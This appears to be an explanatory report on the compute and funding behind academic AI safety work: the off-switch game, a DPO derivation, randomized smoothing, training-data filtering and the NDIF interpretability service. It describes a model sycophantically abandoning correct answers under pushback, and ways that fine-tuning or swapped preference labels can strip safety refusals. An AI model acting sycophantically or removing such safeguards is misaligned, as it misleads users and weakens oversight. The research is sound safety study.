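Later work seeks guarantees based on different assumptions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the original theorem assumes an AI that already tries to serve a human's interests, and that building one is itself an unsolved problem. It offers a way to alter any goal so that the AI accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from Garber and colleagues' version of the game and gives a small set of goals sufficient to guarantee that an agent accepts correction. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), that approach ranks the goals in strict order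 and does not need the agent to be uncertain about human preferences. The same paper describes AssistanceZero, a system that infers what a person is trying to build in the video game Minecraft from more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. AssistanceZero shows that the wider theory behind the off-switch game can guide a working program, though Minecraft is far simpler than the settings where shutdown matters most.

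### Deriving DPO

DPO began with the difficulty of running reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which by 2023 was the most successful way to make a language model behave as people wanted. In RLHF, people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjusts the language model until its responses get high rewards, usually with an algorithm called PPO. This is hard to do on a few GPUs, because several large models have to be in use at once and the language model has to keep writing new responses throughout training.

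Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model and the reinforcement learning are both unnecessary. Their derivation starts from the same objective as RLHF. For a given prompt, let r(y) be the reward for response y, q(y) the probability that the starting model writes it, and p(y) the probability that the model in training writes it. The aim is to choose p to maximise

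E[r(y)] − β × E[log(p(y) / q(y))]

where E averages over responses that the model in training writes. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far p has drifted from q. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the penalty for drifting. Without a penalty, the model could collapse into repeating a few high-scoring responses, or find odd ones that the reward model overrates.

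**Step 1: find the best possible model.** Define a new set of probabilities by multiplying each q(y) by a factor that grows with the reward:

g(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the sum of q(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting g into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of p from g)

Z does not depend on p, so the objective is highest when the divergence is smallest. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when p = g, so the best model is g. The formula for g had already been published, but nobody could use it directly because Z is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

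**Step 2: turn the formula around.** If p is the best model for some reward, that reward must be

r(y) = β log(p(y) / q(y)) + β log Z

**Step 3: compare two responses.** RLHF commonly assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that people prefer response w to response l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

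Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels this term, which removes the intractable sum Z.

**Step 4: write the loss.** Training should make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimising

loss = −log σ(β log(p(w) / q(w)) − β log(p(l) / q(l)))

Everything in this formula is a probability that the two language models can compute directly. A program needs only the starting model, a copy to train and a file of comparisons.

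Suppose the starting model gives the preferred response a probability of 2% and the other response 4%, and β is 0.5. Before training, p equals q, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training raises the preferred response to 6% and lowers the other to 1%, the preferred response becomes 3 times as likely as before and the other a quarter as likely. The difference between the logarithms is then log 3 − log 0.25 = log 12 = 2.48, and half of that is 1.24. Since σ(1.24) is 0.78, the model now implies a 78% chance of the preference people expressed, and the loss has fallen to 0.25.

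The size of each adjustment depends on how wrong the model still is. In the example, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.22 after training. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they used a simpler version without this weighting.

### The evidence in the Stanford paper

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In writing positive film reviews, where a program could score every response, DPO earned more reward than PPO for any given amount of drift from the starting model. When the models summarized Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

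DPO's lead on Reddit summaries was small and depended on the judge. Human volunteers chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when the prompt asked for conciseness and 47% when it didn't. For conversation, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's public collection of 170,000 rated dialogues. The team had no good PPO model for comparison on this task, because the one it found online did no better than an untrained model. DPO matched or beat a much slower method that generates 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest.

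Such a training run needs little computing. If each prompt and response together take about 300 tokens, one pass through 170,000 pairs covers about 10⁸ tokens. The formula for training operations, plus a third for running the starting model alongside, gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Four modern GPUs would finish in under half an hour.

The paper could not show whether DPO would work on much larger models, and Rafailov and colleagues left that question open. Companies answered it.

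### Adoption, and what joined DPO by 2026

The French company Mistral used DPO for the chat version of its Mixtral model, which *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes as the best open-weight model of December 2023. Meta used it for Llama 3, a family whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, Meta found that DPO needed less computing than PPO for large models and performed better. OpenAI let customers fine-tune its models with DPO, as announced in *o1 and new tools for developers*, and Microsoft offered its customers the same for GPT-4o on its Azure cloud. OpenAI is now closing its service. According to its developer guide *Direct preference optimization*, new users can no longer join, and existing customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027.

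The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes variants of direct preference optimization with different requirements. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. ORPO combines preference training with ordinary fine-tuning and doesn't need the starting model as a reference.

Reinforcement learning has also returned in forms that need less computing. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, scores several of the model's responses to a prompt and favours those that beat the group's average. This removes one of the extra networks that PPO needs. For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so no reward model is needed either. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for training with automatic checks and a version of GRPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, does use a reward model. It uses reinforcement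 learning rather than DPO so that the model learns from its own latest responses instead of a fixed set.

DPO is still used, however. *WildTrace* (October 2026) lists it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as one of three key stages in modern training. These accounts are based on published recipes, and the leading closed models may be trained differently.

### How DPO can go wrong

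The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. In the example above, training could also have lowered the preferred response from 2% to 1% and the other from 4% to about 0.17%. The preferred response would be half as likely as before and the other a twenty-fourth as likely, so the ratio would still be 12 and the loss still 0.25. But the model would now write something else almost 99% of the time, and the loss doesn't control what that is.

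This happens in practice, and researchers call it likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In another experiment, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The cause was training pairs whose two responses had similar internal representations in the model, and the paper gives a score for finding such pairs in a dataset. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a change to the loss that keeps the preferred response more likely but narrows the gap between it and the rejected response.

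The data can cause a less visible problem. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a family of open models, factual questions that it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before the DPO stage and 32% afterwards, even though the training data contained no examples of a model doing this.

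Blank and colleagues traced the change to the models that had written the responses. In about half of the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred response and a small model wrote the rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. DPO amplified that difference along with the difference in quality. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping their preference labels produced a rate of 0.6%. Six related methods caused at least as much sycophancy as DPO. But the result depends on how developers build the dataset. For another model, Tülu 3, a judge had picked the better responses from a varied pool of models, and the DPO stage slightly reduced sycophancy.

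### Whether DPO is safety research

There is a fair case for counting DPO as safety research. Rafailov and colleagues present control over a model's behaviour as crucial to building "safe, performant, and controllable" systems. Developers can use DPO to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and its low cost lets university groups study such training themselves.

But DPO also improves products, and some developers use it mainly for that. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference training as a stage that "drives capability gains". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used DPO with code-focused data to train a programming model. The loss doesn't distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones. In the label-swapping experiment, the same prompts and responses made a model more or less sycophantic depending on which response was labelled "preferred". Someone could remove a model's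 refusals in the same way, by swapping the labels in a safety dataset.

DPO is therefore better described as a general training method with important safety uses. Work that applies it to refusals, or finds out why it weakens them, is safety research in a stricter sense. Anyone counting academic contributions has to decide how much of this mixed work to include, and a strict rule would leave out one of the university results that companies have used most.

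The off-switch game is easier to classify, because its only purpose is to keep people in control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a system would probably be less valuable if it let people turn it off, so a company has little reason to pay for the theory unless it already cares about the risk.

### Whether theory is still free of compute

The off-switch game needed no computing beyond drawing a few graphs. Deriving DPO needed none, but persuading people to use it took experiments. The film-review comparison alone involved 22 training runs, and the evidence that DPO works on very large models came from a company that could train them.

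Since October 2026, computing power has also been a way to get proofs. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solve or make progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Even if the failed attempts took equally long, that would be only about 32 hours per success.

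Many universities could afford that much computing for an important theorem, but they don't have access to the model. An advisory group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study warned that private models could create "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". The group asked companies to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly. Until it does, theorists can't use the model, just as researchers can't inspect a closed model's weights.

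How much this threatens academic safety theory depends on what makes the theory difficult. Work like DPO looks more at risk than work like the off-switch game. People already wanted a simpler way to optimise the RLHF objective, the ideas needed were already published, and a short experiment could test any proposal. AI agents have already beaten researchers at devising training methods for small models under similar conditions.

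The off-switch game's contribution was to treat a person's decision to press the switch as evidence about what that person wants. Proving the theorem was not the hard part. Carey then advanced the subject by questioning the theorem's assumptions, as did Garber and colleagues. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that they describe a real machine. OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had already stated, so its success is weak evidence about whether AI can choose good assumptions, though it gives no reason to think AI never will. For now, a university theorist probably has more to gain from formulating problems than from competing with a company to prove theorems.

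### Who did the work and what it took

Both teams were small. At Stanford, three junior researchers led the work together. Rafailov derived the objective, Mitchell wrote the first implementation, and Sharma led part of the training. Their experiments depended on earlier spending by companies, because Anthropic had paid for the dialogue ratings and OpenAI researchers had collected the comparisons of summaries.

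| | Off-switch game | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | University of California, Berkeley | Stanford University |
| Authors | 4, one of them also at OpenAI | 6 |
| Computing | Enough to plot graphs | Fine-tuning of models with up to 6 billion parameters, partly on computers from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models |
| Money | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute, Berkeley Deep Drive Center, US National Science Foundation | Stanford seed grants, US Office of Naval Research, a graduate fellowship |
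| Model access | None | Open-weight models, plus GPT-4 as a judge |
| Users | Other researchers working on shutdown and human oversight | Mistral, Meta, the Olmo developers, and customers of OpenAI and Microsoft |

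## Robustness research: certified image classifiers and filtered training data

A robust AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. The computing needed to test a defence varies widely. In 2019, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used four gaming GPUs to test a way of protecting image classifiers. In 2025, a team from a non-profit, a British government institute and the University of Oxford used 128 data-centre GPUs to test a way of keeping dangerous knowledge out of language models.

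### Voting on noisy copies

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "hummingbird". An attacker can usually cause a wrong answer with a change to the picture that is too small for a person to notice. By 2019 researchers had proposed many defences, and stronger attacks had broken many of them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Most such proofs worked only for networks too small to handle ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

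The exception was randomized smoothing. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for it, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest one possible. The method turns any classifier into a more stable one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Return the class that gets the most votes, or no answer if the vote is too close.

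The noise is much larger than the attacker's change. Noisy copies of the altered picture therefore look much like noisy copies of the original, and the vote can't shift far. The guarantee covers every change smaller than

R = (s/2)(F(pA) − F(pB))

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The classifier assigns a noisy copy of the image to the leading class with probability pA and to the runner-up with probability pB. F is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so a standard normal variable is below F(p) with probability p. The size of a change to the image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

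Suppose s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. F(0.9) is 1.28 and F(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. To reach that limit, an attacker would have to change one pixel value by about 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or a thousand values by about 5 levels each.

The proof is based on the classifier that is easiest to fool. With two classes, this classifier separates them with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size d then lowers the leading class's share of the votes from pA to N(F(pA) − d/s), where N is the normal distribution function. In the example, a change of 0.64 lowers it from 90% to N(0) = 50%, so the class no longer wins. Every other classifier with the same pA withstands changes at least as large.

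This argument doesn't depend on how the network works or how large it is, so a small group could prove a result that also holds for networks it could never afford to train.

### What a certificate costs

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the leading class and 100,000 more to find a value that pA almost certainly exceeds. The chance of issuing a false certificate was at most 0.1%.

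With s = 0.25, the smoothed classifier correctly labeled 67% of unaltered ImageNet images. For 49% of images, it was right and no change smaller than 0.5 could alter its answer. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the images harder to recognize. The best certified accuracy was 37% for changes up to 1 and 12% for changes up to 3.

Training the ImageNet classifier took about three days on four RTX 2080 Ti gaming GPUs. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, so the team certified only 500 of the 50,000 validation images, which comes to about 15 GPU hours. Certifying all of them would have taken the four GPUs 16 days. Classifying an image without certifying it requires far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier was right 65% of the time.

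*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents an alternative without random sampling, objects that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more copies. The second objection seems overstated. By Cohen and colleagues' formula for the best case, in which all the copies agree, cutting the chance from 0.1% to 0.0001% only doubles the number of copies. But the thousands of copies needed in the first place are an obstacle for anyone who wants a certificate with every answer.

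The guarantee is also narrow. It means the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct, and it doesn't cover larger changes that a person would still consider harmless.

### Why chatbots have no such guarantee

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the normal-distribution noise in the theorem has no clear meaning for tokens. A program can add 0.1 to a pixel's brightness but not to a word. A chatbot also writes its answer one token at a time, so thousands of copies may produce thousands of different texts, with no obvious way to count votes.

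Researchers have tried other kinds of noise, such as hiding random words. *CluCERT* (2025) describes this work as limited compared with the work on images, and slow because it runs a large model so many times. For example, suppose a model has 7 billion parameters and each copy of the prompt and answer comes to 500 tokens. At 2 operations per parameter per token, certifying one reply with 100,000 copies takes 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, so a user would wait roughly half an hour for each reply on one modern GPU.

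Reducing the computation needed for a certificate would leave a harder problem, which is that a guarantee about prompts that differ by a few words covers few of the attacks that matter. An image attack is a small change to a harmless picture, but a jailbreak can be a completely new prompt, and adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of an existing one. The original method still works on images given to models that also take text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies the image in a prompt but not the words.

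### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Attackers can also retrain open-weight models. A small amount of fine-tuning can undo safety training, and the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learned the dangerous material. The researchers chose knowledge related to biological weapons and used a harmless stand-in for it in all their tests.

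Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches every document for about 6,000 technical terms that are much more common in papers on the sensitive topics than in ordinary text. More than 90% of documents pass without being flagged. A small language model then estimates whether each flagged document is really about one of the sensitive topics.

The team compared several combinations of these stages. The strong filter skips the second stage and discards every document the first stage flags, about 8% of the main dataset and 9% of a smaller, higher-quality dataset used at the end of training. The weak filter treats the main dataset the same way but applies both stages to the smaller one, discarding 5% of it.

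Running both stages throughout added less than 1% to the operations needed to train a model. That figure understates the computation filtering required, because it leaves out text searches on CPUs. The full filtering run occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or about 2,900 GPU hours. That is 18% of what it took to train one model, though a developer has to filter a dataset only once.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, using the same design as the largest Pythia model that Khandelwal and colleagues timed. The models differed only in their training data, so the team could attribute any differences in knowledge to the filter.

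The team measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test with four choices per question. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the team removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the choices alone, which left 868. In a second version of the test, the model sees each choice separately, and its answer is the one to which it assigns the highest probability.

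| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Sensitive biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so the filtered models showed almost no knowledge on the second measure. They did better on multiple choice, perhaps because some questions still contained clues to their answers. The weak filter had almost no effect on general knowledge.

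### How the filtered models stood up to retraining

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the best earlier defences. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well.

The team then fine-tuned the models on papers about the sensitive topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The model with circuit breaking soon scored as well as an unprotected one. The filtered models improved, but still scored below the unfiltered model after all the training. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models. Many users fine-tune models for innocent reasons and could remove a safeguard by accident.

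The team also found several limits:

- **Information in the prompt.** When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence held up against fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. Filtering therefore offers less protection when a model can search the web.
- **Behaviour rather than facts.** Other groups had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness.
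- **False information.** The team also trained some models on deliberately wrong versions of the papers, hoping to make relearning harder. This was no better than filtering alone.
- **Determined attackers.** Anyone who can fine-tune a model for 10,000 steps can probably continue for longer.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that attackers will find good data harder to get than computing power, and note that WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. The argument is plausible, but the team did not test how well a model relearns from cheaper data. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the paper, states the modest aim of holding off attackers who have little data.

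### What four GPUs could have done

The formula for training operations gives 6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 5.5 × 10¹¹ = 2.3 × 10²² for each model. The actual number was higher, 3.1 × 10²², because the team recomputed intermediate results to save memory. Each model took 15,632 GPU hours, or about five days on the 128 H100s.

Four H100s running at the same speed would need 163 days. The smallest useful experiment, with one filtered and one unfiltered model, would take almost 11 months. Judging by the released models, the project included at least four main training runs and eight versions of the final stage. Together these would take four GPUs nearly two years, far longer than the typical academic in the 2024 survey could use them.

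The team did all of its pre-training under a computing contract worth $476,000, more than three times the price of four H100s in 2024. CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the GPUs used to develop the filters. Prime Intellect, another computing company, helped when the cluster's hardware failed during pre-training. The tampering tests ran on Isambard, a British research cluster. Of all this work, a university group could most easily have done these tests alone, since they took about 17 hours on two H200s.

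The EleutherAI post attributes the lack of earlier public research on the question to such costs. Companies had the computing power, but competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits discouraged them from describing their training data. Several had mentioned filtering out harmful material without saying how they did it or how well it worked.

### Whose work it was

EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, not a university, led *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien, of EleutherAI, led the filtering and pre-training, and Casper, of the institute, led the attacks and the tests of other safeguards. Biderman, also of EleutherAI, had the original idea. Three of the ten authors worked at EleutherAI and seven at the institute. Two of those seven were also at Oxford, so Oxford's share of the authorship is 10% if each author counts equally and those two are split evenly between the institute and Oxford.

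The University of Oxford's (2025) press release could easily give a different impression, because it announced the study as research by Oxford, EleutherAI and the institute, in that order. A count based on listed affiliations could also easily miss university connections. Casper gave an MIT email address but listed only the institute as an affiliation, and a fellowship in Cambridge partly supported O'Brien. These connections don't change who led the work.

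### What smaller groups have tested since

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. Rathi worked at Anthropic and Stanford, and Radford was independent. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

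The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering worked better on larger ones. At the largest size, the model with token filtering was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering. The filtered models still learned to refuse medical questions, despite concern that a model might need to understand a subject to recognize it.

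Glarou and Jaggi (2026), a two-person team at the Swiss university EPFL, went further in *DETER*. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed fine-tuning on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, compared with 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone. The model's general knowledge declined little.

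Filtering looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it withstood 305 million tokens, but the two numbers can't be compared directly. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style, while O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to questions. The models also differed in size, subject and length of training.

Glarou and Jaggi used between one and five GPUs. Training their largest model took roughly 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, which four modern GPUs could do in about a day. By the same formula, each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 180 times as many. Small experiments are better for comparing methods, because a group can train dozens of models. But Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models did too poorly on medical exams to show whether filtering had worked. Testing whether a method removes knowledge that a model could otherwise have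 used requires training a larger model.

Supported groups can help others by releasing the models they train. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered* page lists 18 models, many with copies saved throughout training. A group with two GPUs can look for weaknesses in these models without pre-training anything. O'Brien has since started building Geodesic Research, a lab for compute-intensive safety research.

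### Doubts from biology, and who uses the result

The strongest evidence against relying on filtering comes from models that learn from DNA and protein sequences instead of text. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes a study of such models by researchers at Princeton, Scale AI and elsewhere. According to Scale Labs, fine-tuning could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases, and the models may already have contained useful traces of it. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering protein models was effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

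These results don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, since a protein model may be able to use related sequences that stayed in the data to infer what was removed. It is harder for a language model to infer a specific fact that wasn't in its training data. But more capable language models might get better at this, and nobody has published a test of this kind on a frontier model.

The UK AI Security Institute had already used the result in its advice to developers. Its August 2025 post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names careful selection of training data and a full audit before release as the two most important techniques for managing such models. This counts for less than adoption by an independent body would, because the institute employed most of the paper's authors. The post also mentions that Anthropic had found similar benefits from filtering.

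Companies that keep their models closed have less reason to filter their training data, because they can block dangerous requests and many of their customers want help with biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could still train a filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

| | Randomized smoothing | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
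| Led by | Carnegie Mellon University | EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Authors | 3, one of them also at the Bosch Center for AI | 10, two of them also at Oxford |
| Computing | Four gaming GPUs for about three days to train the ImageNet classifier; 110 seconds to certify an image | 128 H100s for about five days per model, plus filtering and tampering tests |
| Money | Bosch grant for one author | $476,000 computing contract, donated GPUs and a fellowship for one author |
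| Model access | None; the team trained its own classifiers | The team trained its own models; open-weight Llama models helped build the filter, and Claude wrote some test material |
| Users | Other researchers working on certified defences | UK AI Security Institute; researchers at EPFL and elsewhere |

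## Interpretability on shared machines at Northeastern University

O'Brien and colleagues judged their filtered models mainly by their answers to test questions. A wrong answer shows that a model failed to use a fact, but not whether the fact is absent from the model or only suppressed. Interpretability research tries to settle such questions by studying the computation inside a model. It is the largest category of safety papers at machine learning conferences, and most of it requires access to a model's weights.

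Few universities own enough GPUs to load the largest open-weight models. David Bau's group at Northeastern University therefore runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which hosts these models on shared machines so that other researchers can experiment on them over the internet.

### What researchers can do with the weights

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 activations per token.

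*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes a simple experiment on this model. One prompt is an unfinished sentence about which city the Louvre is in, and the model completes it with "Paris". A second prompt is the same sentence about the Colosseum. After an early layer, the researcher replaces the activations for "Louvre" with those for the last token of "Colosseum". The model then completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome".

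This technique, called activation patching, shows that those 4,096 numbers carry enough information about the building at that point in the computation to determine the city. An ordinary API only lets researchers change the prompt, for example by typing "Colosseum" instead of "Louvre". That would also change the answer, but would not show where the model stores the information. Safety researchers use activation patching to find out which activations make a model refuse a request or give a false answer.

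### Memory as the limit

Memory is often a tighter limit than speed for this work. At the usual two bytes per weight, the 8-billion-parameter Llama needs 16 gigabytes, and the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, needs 810. A data-centre GPU such as an A100 or H100 typically has 80 gigabytes, so the larger model needs at least 11 of them just to hold its weights. A typical academic in the 2024 survey had four GPUs, which is too few to hold it.

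Bau described the computers the laboratory used at a workshop in May 2024, according to Gil and Jha's *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). Each researcher had roughly one 48-gigabyte GPU for trying out ideas, enough for a model with up to 24 billion parameters. The department and university shared a handful of machines with eight A100s each. The lab ran larger experiments on outside non-profit clusters with dozens of such machines. Members who studied very large models started with commercial APIs such as GPT-4's, then tried to reproduce the work on open models so that others could check it.

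Limits like these may have influenced what the field studies. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest open-weight model in each of 184 interpretability papers. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored below 40% on the general knowledge test MMLU. In 2019 and 2020, the typical newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the typical model under study. In 2024, it was 10.3 times as large. Hardware is only part of the explanation, since small models are also quicker to run and easier to analyse.

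### From a laptop to a shared model

Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, a free Python package from the same group. The Louvre experiment would go as follows:

1. **Choose a model.** The researcher installs NNsight, registers for a free key and names a model. The laptop downloads only an outline, which lists the model's parts and their sizes but contains no weights.
2. **Write the experiment.** Inside a marked block of code, one line copies the Colosseum activations over the Louvre ones and another saves the model's output. NNsight doesn't run these lines yet. It records them as a graph of operations, each attached to a particular point in the model.
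3. **Send it.** When the block ends, NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF. The code is the same as for a model on the researcher's own machine, apart from a setting that says "remote".
4. **Run it.** NDIF queues the request for the right model. When its turn comes, the server runs the model on the two prompts and carries out each recorded operation as the computation reaches that point. If the model is spread over several GPUs, the software assembles the full list of activations, makes the change and divides the list up again.
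5. **Return the results.** NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher chose to save. This matters because the activations for a large batch of text can be too bulky to send quickly.

Many people can share one loaded copy of a model because each experiment changes only its own run and leaves the stored weights unchanged. Anthropic's earlier internal system, Garçon, let researchers run any code inside a model. That made sharing unsafe, so each user needed a separate copy. NDIF accepts only graphs of operations, which it can keep separate from one another.

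The version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested handled one request at a time. They simulated between 1 and 100 people using the 8-billion-parameter Llama on a single 48-gigabyte GPU, and the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. They planned to process several users' requests together in later versions.

### What sharing saves

Loading a model takes longer than many of the experiments run on it. The table shows how long Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed to load two Llama models and to run activation patching on a batch of 32 examples.

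| | Own machine, loading | Own machine, running | NDIF, loading | NDIF, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 seconds | 2.0 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

Once a model is loaded, researchers get results faster on their own machines. A student who wants to run thousands of experiments on the small Llama is therefore better off using a local GPU if one is free.

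The larger saving is in hardware. A group that wanted its own copy of the 405-billion-parameter Llama would in practice buy two machines with eight GPUs each. At the 2024 price of $130,000 for four H100s, the 16 GPUs would cost $520,000. They would sit idle most of the time. A researcher who runs a two-second experiment and then studies the result for ten minutes uses the machines 0.3% of the time.

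The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern $9 million for NDIF. The same money would have bought private copies for about 17 groups, with nothing left for engineers or electricity. Only those groups would be served, and each copy would need someone to maintain it. The comparison makes NDIF look somewhat cheaper than it is, because it runs on Delta, a public supercomputer at the University of Illinois that NSF also supports.

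Sharing works less well for long jobs. NNsight can also train small additions to a model remotely, and in a simple queue, one user's hour of training would hold up everyone else. Short requests can also be slow when the service is busy. If 50 people each submit a 2.4-second request at once, the last result arrives after two minutes.

### NDIF in 2026

NDIF runs on one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each, for a total of 32 GPUs. It keeps the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models loaded. It lists the 405-billion-parameter Llama and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as "warm", which presumably means it can load them on request. The eight H200s have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, too little to hold both "warm" models at once even if R1 uses one byte per weight.

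Researchers can use the service for free. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the NSF-funded machines are for research and teaching by people with an American affiliation or collaborator, but anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware. A website called Workbench lets people run experiments without writing code. In autumn 2025, NDIF recruited users for a pilot program for loading other models on demand, including versions saved partway through training.

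NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used the service or NNsight, and its online community has over 1,200 members. The number of papers is good evidence that the software is useful, but weaker evidence that the shared machines are, because some of those researchers may have run NNsight on their own GPUs.

The models are also getting old. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and some open-weight models now have trillions of parameters. At one byte per weight, a model with 2 trillion parameters would need 2,000 gigabytes of memory, nearly twice what the H200 machine has. NDIF has closed much of the gap in access to the open models of two years ago, but companies can again study larger models.

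### Sparse autoencoders and AxBench

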